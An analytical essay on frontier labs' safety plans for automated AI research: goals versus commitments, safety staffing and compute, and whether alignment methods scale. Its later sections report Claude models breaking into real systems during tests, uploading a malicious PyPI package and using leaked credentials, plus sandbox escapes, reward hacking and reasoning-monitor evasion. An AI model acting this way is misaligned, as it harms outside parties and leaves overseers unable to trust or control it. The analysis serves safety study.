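The jailbreak goal shows how well a dated public goal can work. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and abandoned goals, describes an automated system the company built to find ways past the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with participants in its bug bounties between April and September 2026, using the same eight questions on three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier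 generation, and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

The result is impressive, and Anthropic set the test in advance, when it was only moderately confident of passing. But Anthropic also ran the comparison and judged the outcome, and it had not yet published the detailed account it promised. The system addresses misuse by customers, one of the risks developers already understand best, so the result provides little evidence about whether a research model would sabotage its successor.

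The abandoned goal was much closer to that question. Anthropic had planned to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards against Claude's constitution, the document in which it explains how it wants Claude to behave. It had also planned to make its alignment assessments more rigorous by adding interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and by testing its methods on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

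Anthropic did much of this. It made interpretability an important part of its assessments and included interpretability evidence in all its recent system cards. It ran the check on training data, found nothing its existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped running it routinely. It later repeated the check on another sample and again found nothing.

That may mean the data was fine. But the check was only meant to find serious conflicts with the constitution that Claude itself could detect. If Claude had a blind spot, the check would probably have missed any conflicts there, and the result would have looked just as reassuring.

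Anthropic acknowledges that its tests with deliberately misaligned models were less extensive than it had intended. Those tests are especially important for automated research because they measure whether an assessment would catch a model that is hiding its misalignment. When a normal model passes an assessment, the result alone doesn't show whether the model is aligned or the assessment missed the problem. If researchers made the model misaligned on purpose, they know that a pass means the assessment missed it.

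The dropped goal had also committed Anthropic to assess any significantly more capable internal model it used for large-scale, fully autonomous research, within a reasonable period of starting to use it. The policy still lists systematic alignment assessments among Anthropic's plans, but without a date. The only specific promise Anthropic kept from the old goal is to update its public constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on a new version. The company is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective, so a better one may follow. When it passed its threshold for automated research, it had dated goals for security, safeguards and policy, but none for alignment.

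### The two policy goals

Anthropic promised that by July 2026 it would propose ways to manage the risks of the whole industry, and it considers that its Advanced AI Framework achieved this policy goal. As Anthropic describes it, the framework would require developers of the most capable models to test for severe risks, use independent evaluators, and disclose risk assessments and safety incidents. In October the company added two goals that relate more directly to automated research.

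Anthropic is due to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments can support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The proposal should cover how to fund these evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence. Anthropic has some experience to draw on. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

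The other goal, due on 15 January, concerns the speed of AI development. Anthropic's existing proposals are meant to stop the deployment of dangerous systems. The company now thinks governments may also need to control the pace, because automated research could move faster than regulation and safety work. It can meet this goal with either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one.

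Neither goal was due by the end of November, and Anthropic still listed both as open. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, covers both subjects in what Amodei calls an early outline of possible legislation. His five principles include embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally. Regulators could block either step if they found the risk unacceptable.

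Given the outline, Anthropic will probably publish something on both subjects, but turning it into law will be harder. In October, Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the ideas about pace were so new that his team was still working out whether they could become policy language. The AI policy blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

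### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's plans

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a stricter rule for full automation but gives far less detail. At the High level of self-improvement, the framework requires stronger security. For the Critical level, OpenAI had not decided which safeguards would be good enough, and the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has.

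As written, this promise is firmer than Anthropic's, because OpenAI has to stop if it does not know how to make a system safe. But it gives OpenAI's staff little to prepare, because the company has not yet specified the safeguards. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, can start building an archive of internal records a year early. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI can also relax its own requirements, provided it announces the change and meets some other conditions.

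OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the rule on halting may change before any model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement. The automated researcher that OpenAI aims to build by 2028 could speed up progress enough to reach that level even under human supervision, because one of the two indicators depends only on the pace of progress.

Google DeepMind's framework focuses on whether people can see a model's reasoning. Once a model might be able to undermine human control, the company's main measure is automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Some models may become able to evade that monitoring, and Google DeepMind leaves further measures for them to research. The company has also extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that greatly speed up AI development. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence,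 that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting.

Monitoring written reasoning takes few resources and works on today's models, as long as they write out their difficult reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist has warned that his company can rely on this check less and less. If Google DeepMind's models develop in the same way, Google DeepMind's main safety measure will weaken at about the time it is most needed, and the replacement does not exist yet.

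All three companies are much more specific about the models they have than about the systems they expect. This is partly unavoidable, because nobody can design detailed controls for a system whose abilities are unknown. To deal with this uncertainty, Anthropic sets itself goals, OpenAI promises to stop, and Google DeepMind relies on research that may not be finished in time.

### Public goals or binding commitments

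Anthropic used to make a promise like OpenAI's. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this commitment with the current combination of company plans, industry recommendations and public goals.

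Anthropic's main argument for the change is that one company cannot control the total risk. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The company acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

It also argues that detailed promises about future systems become outdated. Earlier versions of the policy listed the controls each level would require, and Anthropic later found such lists too rigid. A goal the company sets a few months ahead can reflect what its engineers have learned since then. Anthropic also hopes that publishing these goals will push its departments to cooperate on work that competes with commercial priorities.

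When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Public goals could spread in the same way, but his evidence is his own recruiting experience, and he does not measure how often other companies changed.

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode charged that the new policy abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. His charge is part of a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei answered by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its support for California's AI safety law, very aggressive filtering of biological requests and the delayed release of its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees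 that these were large sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced the decision.

Decisions like these are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but weaker evidence of what it would do at the automated-research threshold, where holding back could cost much more. A binding commitment is useful in that situation because the company decides what to do before the pressure begins. It is less useful if the company can rewrite it, and Anthropic's original commitment lasted less than two and a half years.

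Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* contains a more basic objection. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, but he considers even the best practices at Anthropic "woefully inadequate" for future systems. If he is right, it matters less whether the company calls its measures goals or commitments, since it could carry them all out and still fail. He also points out that by trying to lead the industry, Anthropic encourages its competitors to develop powerful AI faster.

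Anthropic's record on its goals partly supports both sides. By late November its archive held five goals, four completed and one retired, a respectable result for nine months. But Anthropic graded all five itself. One completed goal was to write an internal report on how long to keep customer data, and after finishing it the company decided not to set a possible follow-up goal. The policy provides for outside reviews about once a year, which check whether Anthropic follows its procedures but not whether the measures work.

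The goals seem to work best where engineers can tell when they have finished, as with the jailbreak system. Alignment is harder to measure, and Anthropic gave up its alignment goal. A binding commitment would have forced the company to decide what to do when it could not show enough progress, even though alignment would have been just as hard to measure. Because the goal was not binding, Anthropic could retire it and continue.

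Legislation could resolve part of the dispute, because a rule that applied to every developer would remove Anthropic's main reason for not binding itself. GovAI notes that regulation in California, New York and the European Union has already built on voluntary policies of this kind. The wording of Anthropic's policy therefore has some importance outside the company, since lawmakers may copy a weak standard as readily as a strong one. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in autumn 2026 would let the US Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards, if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. Cimino said the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law.

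## How staff, computing power and time are split between the two

A safety plan can include a measure and a target date but no figure for staff or computing power. OpenAI gave a figure in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of its computing power to research on AI systems that did not exist yet. It also set up a separate team, which lasted ten months, to do this research.

### OpenAI's three teams of 2023

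By December 2023 OpenAI had divided its safety work among three teams, according to The Decoder and McKay's *OpenAI Outlines “Preparedness Framework” to Systematically Track and Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Safety Systems dealt with the misuse of current models. Superalignment looked for ways to make superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) safe. Preparedness worked between these two, on new dangers that might appear as frontier models improved.

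The Preparedness team also had to connect the other two teams. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* lists the questions behind the team's work, including how dangerous misuse of frontier systems is now and will become. Under the framework OpenAI published that December, the team tested models, forecast risks and reported to an internal advisory group, and could ask both other teams for help.

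OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) based the case for a separate Superalignment team on the premise that existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones, which they can usually do with a chatbot but could not do reliably with a system much smarter than they are. A footnote adds that good behaviour learned in training might not carry over to real use, and that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision.

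If the premise is right, a developer could make all its current products safe and still be unprepared for AI that automates AI research. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of alignment, mainly by building an AI system that could do alignment research. This work was to be added to the existing safety work on ChatGPT, so in principle neither would take resources from the other. But the two overlapped, because the team expected to study many of its problems on current models.

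### What the Superalignment team received

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received close to that amount. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had to rely on the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budgets. One of the six said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

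Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. The sources disagreed about when the problem began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another said it had existed from the start. Several thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win an argument over chips.

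The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce. Suppose that the computers OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team which of these schedules applied:

| Reading of the pledge | Years 1 to 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 units a year | 20 units | 80 units |
| 5% every year | 5 units a year | 5 units | 20 units |
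| Most of it at the end | 1 or 2 units a year | 14 to 17 units | 20 units |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still been on schedule. The pledge also covered only computers secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's capacity then doubled, the team would get only 10% of the new total, even on the most generous reading.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team, which had about 25 members, and moved the rest to other groups. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, then described a different approach that put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make later ones safe. They wanted a "very tight feedback loop" and thought they would learn how to proceed from experience with real models.

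The team never had the resources to find out whether its research would have worked, so its end is little evidence either way. It does show that work on future systems has a weak claim to resources when it competes for them every quarter with products that are nearly ready.

### Where OpenAI put the work afterwards

OpenAI did not set up another team of the same kind. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI that she left at the end of 2024 after the company had disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. By December 2025, when SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was looking for a new head of preparedness, the preparedness team, which covers emerging dangers, had become part of the Safety Systems organisation, which covers current models.

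Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, described in court in May 2026 how the company organised its safety work after dissolving its Superalignment team. According to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), he listed groups for safety systems, preparedness, alignment, the rules for model behaviour, and investigations. He said other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and to AGI Readiness, another dissolved team. None of the groups, as he described them, works only on future systems.

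*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI reorganised again in July and put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him, at first temporarily. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

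The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team at the end of July and given its subjects to senior staff elsewhere. OpenAI denied this to Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks, so someone at OpenAI is responsible for automated research, but as one dangerous capability among several.

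Merging safety with research helps because people close to a model's training can correct the model before it is finished. The risk is that safety work will lose out, as Superalignment did, because the same executive now has to weigh a delay to research against a safety project with no deadline.

OpenAI also lost experienced staff in October 2026, when it fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, while they call this a pretext and say the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. Three people out of about 200 is a small loss, but they warned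 that the firings were also discouraging their former colleagues from speaking up, an effect that staff counts don't measure.

### Prepare first or work on live models

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), AI safety researcher Josh Clymer lays out a plan for a hypothetical responsible developer. He recommends that the developer spend most of its safety resources on preparation until AI substantially speeds up AI research. His three priorities are raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to obtain safety research from AI systems, and preparing extreme security.

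The main reason to prepare first is that good behaviour today may be a poor predictor of how later systems will behave. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that a model's good conduct as a chatbot is "very little evidence" of how it will behave when it is more capable and works more independently. David Robinson, who resigned from a senior safety post at OpenAI in October 2026, also wants new science before anyone builds systems far beyond the present ones, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*.

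The opposite rule, close to what Altman and Brockman described in 2024, is to prioritize work on live models because it builds the tools, habits and evidence that later systems will need. For example, after Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model, turned out to be prone to reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring of a task), Anthropic built tools to monitor its training tasks and extended them with each generation of models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how a handful of classifiers became an automated review of every training environment.

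But by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month while it rebuilt the system. The example supports both rules. Anthropic had a system to rebuild only because it had worked on live models for a year, but that work had not prepared it for the volume that came with faster research.

Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, combines the two kinds of work in *The Checklist* (2024). He divides AI development into three chapters: preparation, a period in which AI is roughly as capable as people and helps greatly with research, and life with broadly superhuman AI. Most of the work falls in the first chapter, though the later chapters are often the reason for doing it. He presents this as his own view and expects most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points.

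Each chapter in his plan produces something the next one needs:

- In the first chapter, people align models well enough to get useful research out of them. In the second, those models do much of the work of aligning superhuman systems, which has to be finished before the third.
- Safeguards from the first chapter go into use in the second, when much of the safety teams' work is to check that they behave as expected.
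- Tests have to be ready one level early. A company whose models have reached one of Anthropic's safety levels should already have strong tests for the next.

Bowman also proposes that the company keep a few draft safety cases for situations it might face, and give priority to research projects that could fill a gap in one of them. This would work better than splitting resources by a fixed percentage, because the company would judge projects on current and future models by the same standard, which is the missing evidence each would provide.

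His plan makes staying close to the frontier perhaps the top priority of the first chapter, since safety researchers need access to the most capable models. By that reasoning, computing power used to build better models counts partly as preparation for safety. But better models also bring the next chapter closer, so a developer could follow the plan sincerely and still run out of time to prepare.

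The two rules differ most when a developer has to postpone something. The choice then depends largely on whether current techniques will carry over. Leike, who helped write Superalignment's premise, now leads alignment research at Anthropic and sees each generation of models becoming more aligned. But in January 2026 he wrote that the field was still working "on easy mode" because the models were not really superhuman.

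The split also depends on how much time is left. A developer with ten years left can take on a project that is slow to produce results, but with one year left it may do better to finish ordinary security work, even if it cares only about future systems. Clymer's rule also has an end point, which Anthropic may already have passed. METR estimates that the company's progress has doubled, which looks like the kind of speedup that the preparation should have come before.

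### Anthropic's decisions in 2026

In May, Anthropic delayed the first phase of one of its "moonshot" security projects and put the resources into its broad security improvements, which it judged would do more for safety. The project was to show what the company's work would look like under extreme security, with isolated networks and very limited remote connections, and how much productivity it would lose. The first phase, an inventory of the necessary components with rough costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. Ten days before that date, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September.

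Anthropic also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. This is the clearest argument by a developer in 2026 for doing near-term work first. Anthropic argued that extreme security might not be ready soon enough to help, but did not claim that it was unimportant.

It seems too harsh to call the decision a mistake, as Clymer's rule would because extreme security is one of his three priorities. The improvements Anthropic chose also protect future models, and it postponed the project by four and a half months rather than cancelling it. But an inventory is most useful early, because it shows which components take longest to obtain. Anthropic judged that it had finished the inventory by the end of September, about six weeks before it told investors that it had met its automated-research threshold. The original schedule would have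 left almost six months.

A larger shift of staff had begun in early April, when Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort that could take priority over other work, including research. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers from model training to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs. Anthropic's account dates the engineers' move to months before the response to the summer's incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move as part of that response.

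The company gave three reasons for acting in April. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using far more autonomous agents, and its infrastructure was growing quickly. All three become more pressing as AI takes over research. Some of the resulting measures, such as blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, would restrict a future research agent as much as a present one. This is good evidence that near-term security work can also help prepare for automated AI research.

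Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July happened. The 150 extra engineers did not help there because nobody had thought to assign them to that work. Clymer's priorities would not obviously have prevented the problem either, because it was an ordinary configuration error in a current test.

Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if progress on safety was too slow, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei writes that the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company is also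 moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions new computing systems to protect model weights from theft.

A delay like this, unlike extra computing power, lets safety staff finish a measure before the model that needs it exists. But as research speeds up, each week of delay means giving up more progress.

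### What the published figures leave out

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that the company had moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources from training new models to safety, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*. OpenAI also said its new safety monitoring requires about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).

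The second figure happens to match the 2023 pledge, but the pledge was for 20% of a fixed stock of computers, to be used for research on future systems. The overhead is for monitoring current models, and it comes on top of the work that OpenAI monitors. Every 100 units of that work therefore require another 20, which is a sixth of the new total.

| Figure | Who gave it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
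| About 200 people in safety at OpenAI, May 2026 | Kolter, in court | How many prepare for future systems |
| 5–10% of computing power moved to safety, September 2026 | Chen | How much safety had before, and what counts as safety |
| About 20% extra computing power for monitoring, August 2026 | OpenAI | How much of the company's work it monitors |
| Roughly 150 product engineers moved, from April 2026 | Anthropic | How many people already worked on security |
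| More than 100 further technical staff, November 2026 | Amodei | What they will do, and for how long |

All these figures come from the companies or people who help run them, and none separates work on current models from preparation for automated research. Most describe a change, which is hard to interpret without knowing the starting point. For example, an extra 5% of OpenAI's total computing power would more than triple safety's share if it had been 2%, but increase it by a quarter if it had been 20%. None of the figures covers Google DeepMind.

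Estimates for the whole field don't show this split either. Transformer puts the number of full-time researchers thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI at around 100 when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model and about 600 by 2025, still a small part of AI research. Kolter's figure of 200 for OpenAI isn't directly comparable with that total, because it includes staff who work on everyday guardrails and policies.

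Some of the missing information would be hard for even a willing company to produce. An engineer who restricts what an AI agent can access is both protecting today's systems and preparing for later ones, and any rule for dividing their time between the two would be arbitrary. Computing power is easier to count. Each quarter, a developer could publish the share of its computing power that goes to safety, using the same definition each time, and separately list the projects that only a future system would need. Outside evaluators with access to internal records could check both.

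Even then, computing power may no longer be the main limit on safety research. Superalignment's members could not get enough chips in 2024. But in 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said alignment work across the industry was already running at maximum speed, and told Time that safety concerns now limit development as much as access to computing power does. If he is right, giving safety research a larger share of the chips would help less than delaying the start of the next model.

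## Whether alignment training and testing carry over

A delay gives safety staff more time with a model, but most of them would use it to apply the alignment methods they already have. They train the model to behave as its developer intends, test whether it does, fix the problems they find and release it. OpenAI founded its Superalignment team on the premise that such techniques would not scale to superintelligence. By December 2026 developers had enough experience with capable agents to check parts of that premise, but they had no experience with a system that does research entirely on its own.

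### How developers align a model

Alignment work starts with a written description of good behaviour, which Anthropic calls Claude's constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec. The model then learns from examples and reinforcement learning. Some training tasks exist only to teach restraint. For example, Anthropic takes an ordinary task, adds a legitimate obstacle that makes the task impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

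Before release, staff run the alignment assessment. It includes fixed sets of test tasks, which make it easy to compare one model with the next, and simulated scenarios. An automated auditor often runs the scenarios. This is a model that plays the people and computer systems involved and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also uses interpretability to look for internal states that do not match what the model writes.

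When staff find a problem, they change the training. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy. After release, developers watch how people and agents use the model and turn the failures they find into new tests.

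Each step depends on an assumption:

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Describing the intended behaviour | The description gives usable guidance in situations its writers did not foresee |
| Training on examples and feedback | The graders can tell good work from bad |
| Assessment | The model behaves in tests much as it does in use |
| Repair | The change removes the cause as well as the symptom |
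| Release and learning from use | Someone notices failures while the developer can still undo them |

The honesty reward shows that grading can already go wrong on simple work, since the grader mistook disclaimers for honesty.

### The case that the cycle will keep working

Google DeepMind makes a detailed version of this case in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, April 2025). The paper assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not jump sharply as developers add computing power and research effort. Each system would then be only somewhat more capable than the last, so researchers could try a safety method on it, see where the method was starting to fail, and fix the method before a stronger system made the failure dangerous.

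The paper applies this reasoning only to AI up to a level it calls "Exceptional AGI", which matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves open whether much more powerful systems will need a different approach. The first AI that could replace a developer's research staff would probably fall within that limit, but the systems it went on to build might soon exceed it.

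Progress can also be continuous in this sense and very fast, because continuity here relates capabilities to computing power and research effort, not to calendar time. Suppose a developer takes three months to find, understand and repair a failure. If a new generation arrives every twenty weeks, the 2024 pace implied by OpenAI's framework, the repair is ready before the next generation. If one arrives every four weeks, as at OpenAI's Critical level, three more generations arrive before the repair is ready, even if capabilities never jump.

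OpenAI has reasoned similarly. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, where developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. It therefore prefers to release models step by step.

Jan Leike's argument rests more on results. In *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable* (2026), he points to Anthropic's automated audits, which found less misaligned behaviour in successive models. He argues that if researchers can measure misalignment, they can reduce it by trial and error. They also don't have to align superintelligence themselves, because a well-aligned model about as good as they are at alignment research could help align the next one. But he also cautions that the field is still "on easy mode", which is close to his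 critics' main point.

### The case that it will fail when it matters most

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, agrees with Leike that current models are fairly well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he says he is still worried because developers have hardly met the difficult parts of alignment yet. People can still read and check most of what a model produces, but when they no longer can, they will need other ways to supervise it. A model may also behave well in training for the wrong reasons, which may only become apparent in a new situation. He is especially concerned about training on long tasks in the real world, because it could favour models that gather resources and influence, which help with almost any goal.

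Automated research combines these difficulties because the work is hard to check, leads into unfamiliar situations by design, and takes a long time. So if Hubinger is right, Leike's falling audit scores are good news about current models but weak evidence about the systems that matter most, those that automate research.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that researchers can run experiments only before any AI could overpower humanity, but their methods have to work after that point. If the methods fail then, nobody will be left to correct them. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers test thoroughly on the ground and still sometimes lose, because space differs from the test chamber and they cannot bring the probe back for repairs.

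Continuity only partly answers this argument. Even if progress is perfectly smooth, some system will be the first that could succeed in taking control. Developers will have studied a slightly weaker system by then, which helps if the two behave alike, but helps much less if the weaker one behaved well because it expected to be caught. But "no second try" assumes that a single failure is enough for a system to take control. If a developer runs many copies under several independent safeguards, a misaligned model might fail in small ways first and give people a chance to react.

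Mowshowitz accepts gradual release for present models but expects abrupt changes at which existing precautions stop working. He thinks these will probably coincide with large gains in capability, which would both break the precautions and make a failure more harmful. He considers staged release useful only if the developer also uses it to work out when to stop. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, he adds that releasing models and fixing their failures can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem, but becomes a "time bomb" if they keep patching symptoms.

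The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether today's small failures resemble the large failures people fear. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence on this question.

### Claude's attacks on real systems

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In September it disclosed a fourth case, from January. All four models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice target to retrieve secret information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment, which an outside company had built, left the connection open.

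The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the model reached the internet early in the exercise and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One system leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, so the damage was small.

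In its written reasoning, the model mostly described the internet as simulated. At one point it noted that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it wrote that uploading to the real site would be an actual attack and unacceptable, but then it decided that the site was probably simulated and continued.

Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing each result from the incident, without the context, to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real in about 1% of its steps.

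Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. In replays from just before the model committed to its plan, clearer signs of a real system raised the rate at which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, the same as before. Telling the model explicitly that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by that route.

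Reminders to stay within the task lost much of their effect within three turns. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. This is worrying for research agents, which may work for days after reading their instructions.

The other models made different mistakes:

- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into another organisation's system. It stopped after recognising a real company's name, but in replays from that point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.
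- Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had nearly the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. When researchers asked who had authorised this, it conceded every time that nobody had.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for ending the task did not work, so it went on to attack outside systems, trying to give up seven more times along the way.

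Several of these failures have ordinary fixes. When Anthropic replayed the research model's case and gave it permission to end a broken task without penalty, the model always ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A clear notice that access was forbidden stopped Opus 4.7 completely. The open connection, the impossible tasks and the vague instructions were faults in how people had set up the tests.

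But an aligned model should behave acceptably even when people make such mistakes. Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no sign that the models coordinated, hid their actions or had goals beyond the exercise. These faults are milder than the misalignment Yudkowsky and Soares fear, but a research agent with the same habits could explain away a failed safety check as easily as a real security certificate.

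### Why testing gave no warning

Anthropic says its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both behaviours, but Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a real and a simulated environment and could not be solved within its limits.

That gap was a fault in how the method was used, and Anthropic has since added such a scenario to its standard tests. Anthropic expects that other gaps remain, because a model can misbehave under far more conditions than anyone can simulate. This is a limit of the method itself, and fully autonomous research would make it worse by putting models in situations that no test designer has seen.

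Anthropic ran two of its new scenarios on eight models. One recreates the capture-the-flag incidents and records severely harmful actions, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. The other gives a model programming tasks it can complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it works in.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
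|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Escape attempts fell a great deal in the newer models, which supports Leike's view. The figures for harmful actions are less encouraging, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, though they did much better than Mythos 5. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact ranking, because the results depend on how the automated auditor works, and the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour.

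A deeper problem is that models took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. These runs therefore cannot show what a model would do if it believed the systems were real. More realistic scenarios would help, but a more capable model will also be better at spotting unrealistic details.

Training may add to the problem. Models train mostly in simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this makes them assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. During training, Mythos 5 sometimes justified using a colleague's credit card or bypassing a login by pointing out that the website was only a mock-up. Such episodes made up about 0.025% of the total and were concentrated in tasks where a flaw blocked the intended solution.

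### What went wrong in training

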